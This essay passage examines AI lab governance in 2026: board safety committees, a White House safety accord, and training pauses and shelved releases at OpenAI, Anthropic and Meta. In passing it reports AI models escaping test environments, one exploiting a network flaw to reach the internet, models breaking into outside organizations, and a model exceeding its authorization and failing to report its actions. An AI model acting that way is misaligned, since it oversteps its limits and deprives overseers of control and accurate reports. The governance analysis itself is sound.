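OpenAI's later statements don't support the claim that the board lost this function. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, would join the committee. The Foundation described the committee as part of its own board, overseeing safety and security across all of OpenAI, including the company. If the four earlier members have stayed, three of the committee's five members also vote on the company's board.

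According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, a staff group may review the company's determinations about risk and the committee may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open whether the committee, despite its formal position, sees every important decision.

In 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. This differs from the change AI Brief described, because the committee consists of directors, not employees. It could still affect what the directors hear, since the person in charge of the safety teams is now also responsible for research, which safety delays would slow.

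### Board committees under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should control and monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, and have an independent outsider check them too. The fourth layer is an independent board committee that oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the outsider, and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

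The outside auditor's direct line to the committee is probably the most useful part, because it bypasses the chief executive. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. A chief executive who could choose a lenient auditor would regain some control.

The committee's listed duties don't include the power to stop a launch. Because the committee has to make sure the company fixes problems, it could reasonably insist on delaying a launch until a problem is fixed, but a chief executive could reply that an update after the launch is enough. Neither side could use the accord to settle the dispute in court, because it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

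A board safety and risk committee would be much stronger at some labs than at others. At Anthropic, its members could come from the Long-Term Benefit Trust's four directors, who have enough votes to dismiss Dario Amodei if he ignored them. At Meta and SpaceX, even members with no other ties to management would depend on the founder for their seats.

### What OpenAI paused and shelved

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. On August 7, 2026, the company announced it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*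 (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no figures for either. It did estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

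Other circumstances limited the disruption. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. By September 1, only 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI was promising in *Path to Astra* (2026) to make the model available soon.

The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a research model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI later said this pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

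On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference, when a new model would have attracted a lot of attention. But the company had added two other models to its range the week before and expected to release more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held this one back even if it had cared only about its customers.

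### What Anthropic and Meta changed

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its main safety policy. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A pledge with that condition does nothing in a close race, which is when a chief executive is most tempted to skip testing. One argument for the change is that a lone pause achieves little if a rival builds the same model a month later.

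Six months later, Anthropic did pause some of its work. It wrote on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In November, it also delayed pretraining.

Meta's case is the least documented of these. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He said this while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful.

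The table lists these decisions in order. "Unclear" means the board may have asked for the decision, approved it, heard about it afterward or played no part in it.

| Decision in 2026 | Known commercial cost | Who decided or announced it | Did the board act? | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | None; it avoids a possible later cost | Anthropic | Unclear | Competition from other labs |
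| OpenAI pauses some training, August | "Great cost and delays," no figure | OpenAI; Altman explained it | Unclear | Hugging Face breach, threat of action in the Senate |
| Anthropic pauses some training, August | Several weeks of some work, no figure | Anthropic | Unclear | Its own models' breaches of outside organizations |
| Meta delays a Muse model, by September | Unknown | Meta; Zuckerberg mentioned it | Unclear | A testing incident that Meta disclosed in August |
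| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | 11 days; a competitive disadvantage | OpenAI | Unclear | The latest escape, calls for the industry to slow down |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Sales of one model, no figure | OpenAI; its head of safety systems explained it | Unclear | The same, plus executives' meeting with Trump the next day |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks; shares rose that day | Amodei announced it | Unclear | Criticism from the AI safety community |

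OpenAI's two posts about the August pause don't mention the board. This is only weak evidence that the board did nothing, because the Safety and Security Committee keeps its proceedings confidential and a company might present a directors' demand as its own decision. But the committee's power to act doesn't prove that it acted.

### Whether tenure explains these decisions

If a leader's protection from removal had a large effect, labs with different removal rules should have reacted differently to similar problems. By early September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, and by the middle of the month all three had reported slowing something down.

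Zuckerberg is much better protected from removal than Altman or Amodei, but all three made similar choices, so there is no sign here that this protection has a large effect. It may still have some effect, since three labs are too few to rule one out and a secure leader might have paused for longer.

A leader's job security does not seem to produce caution reliably either. Amodei had little reason to fear that the Trust would dismiss him for being too careful, yet Anthropic dropped its pledge while he was in charge. He was still chief executive when the company later paused twice. Events between February and August probably explain the change better than his tenure does. The most obvious was the discovery that Anthropic's own models had broken into other organizations.

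The timing of OpenAI's pauses also fits the incidents. Its August pause followed the Hugging Face breach, and its September pause began with another escape. Fortune reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," but acknowledged that the breach had made the work more urgent.

TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate at the time of the August pause. Not all political pressure favored caution, since Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax."

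OpenAI's framework had also committed it in advance to pausing once a model reached the Critical level. In another post from August, OpenAI compared its response to the steps it took in June 2025, when its models approached the framework's "High" level for biology. A chief executive who follows a published rule can cite it when investors complain, whether or not the board has the power of dismissal. Breaking the rule just after a public breach would also have embarrassed OpenAI.

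However, a company can usually rewrite such a rule, as Anthropic did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its own framework while its largest run was still on hold, though its stated aim was to add safeguards. A board could make these rules more durable by requiring its own consent to any change that weakens them. Directors could then object before a dangerous model exists, when a refusal would do the lab little harm. This power would be of little use if the directors were as worried about competitors as the chief executive is.

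Altman said in August that the pause kept OpenAI's commitment to intervene if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. He also called for industry-wide safety standards. If rivals paused at the same time, each would lose fewer customers, and a chief executive would have less reason to fear a commercially minded board. Coordination could therefore make delays more likely without changing the chief executive's tenure.

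The lengths of the pauses don't help much in comparing leaders, because the pauses differed in scope. Anthropic delayed only one stage of training for one model, by at least six weeks, while OpenAI stopped nearly all training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's pause may have cost more despite being shorter, so Anthropic's longer delay is weak evidence that a leader who answers to trustees with no financial stake can be more cautious.

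The table also leaves out every request for a delay that a chief executive refused, because labs rarely announce those. Google DeepMind and SpaceX don't appear in it, but their leaders may have agreed to delays without publicity. A lab's safety committee could fill part of this gap by publishing how many delays testers asked for each year, how many the chief executive accepted, and how many the committee had to impose. If testers at each of two labs asked for 20 delays, and one chief executive accepted 15 while the other accepted 5, that still wouldn't prove that tenure made the difference, since one group of testers might ask more readily. A change in one lab's figures after it altered its dismissal rule would be better evidence, if no major incident happened at the same time.
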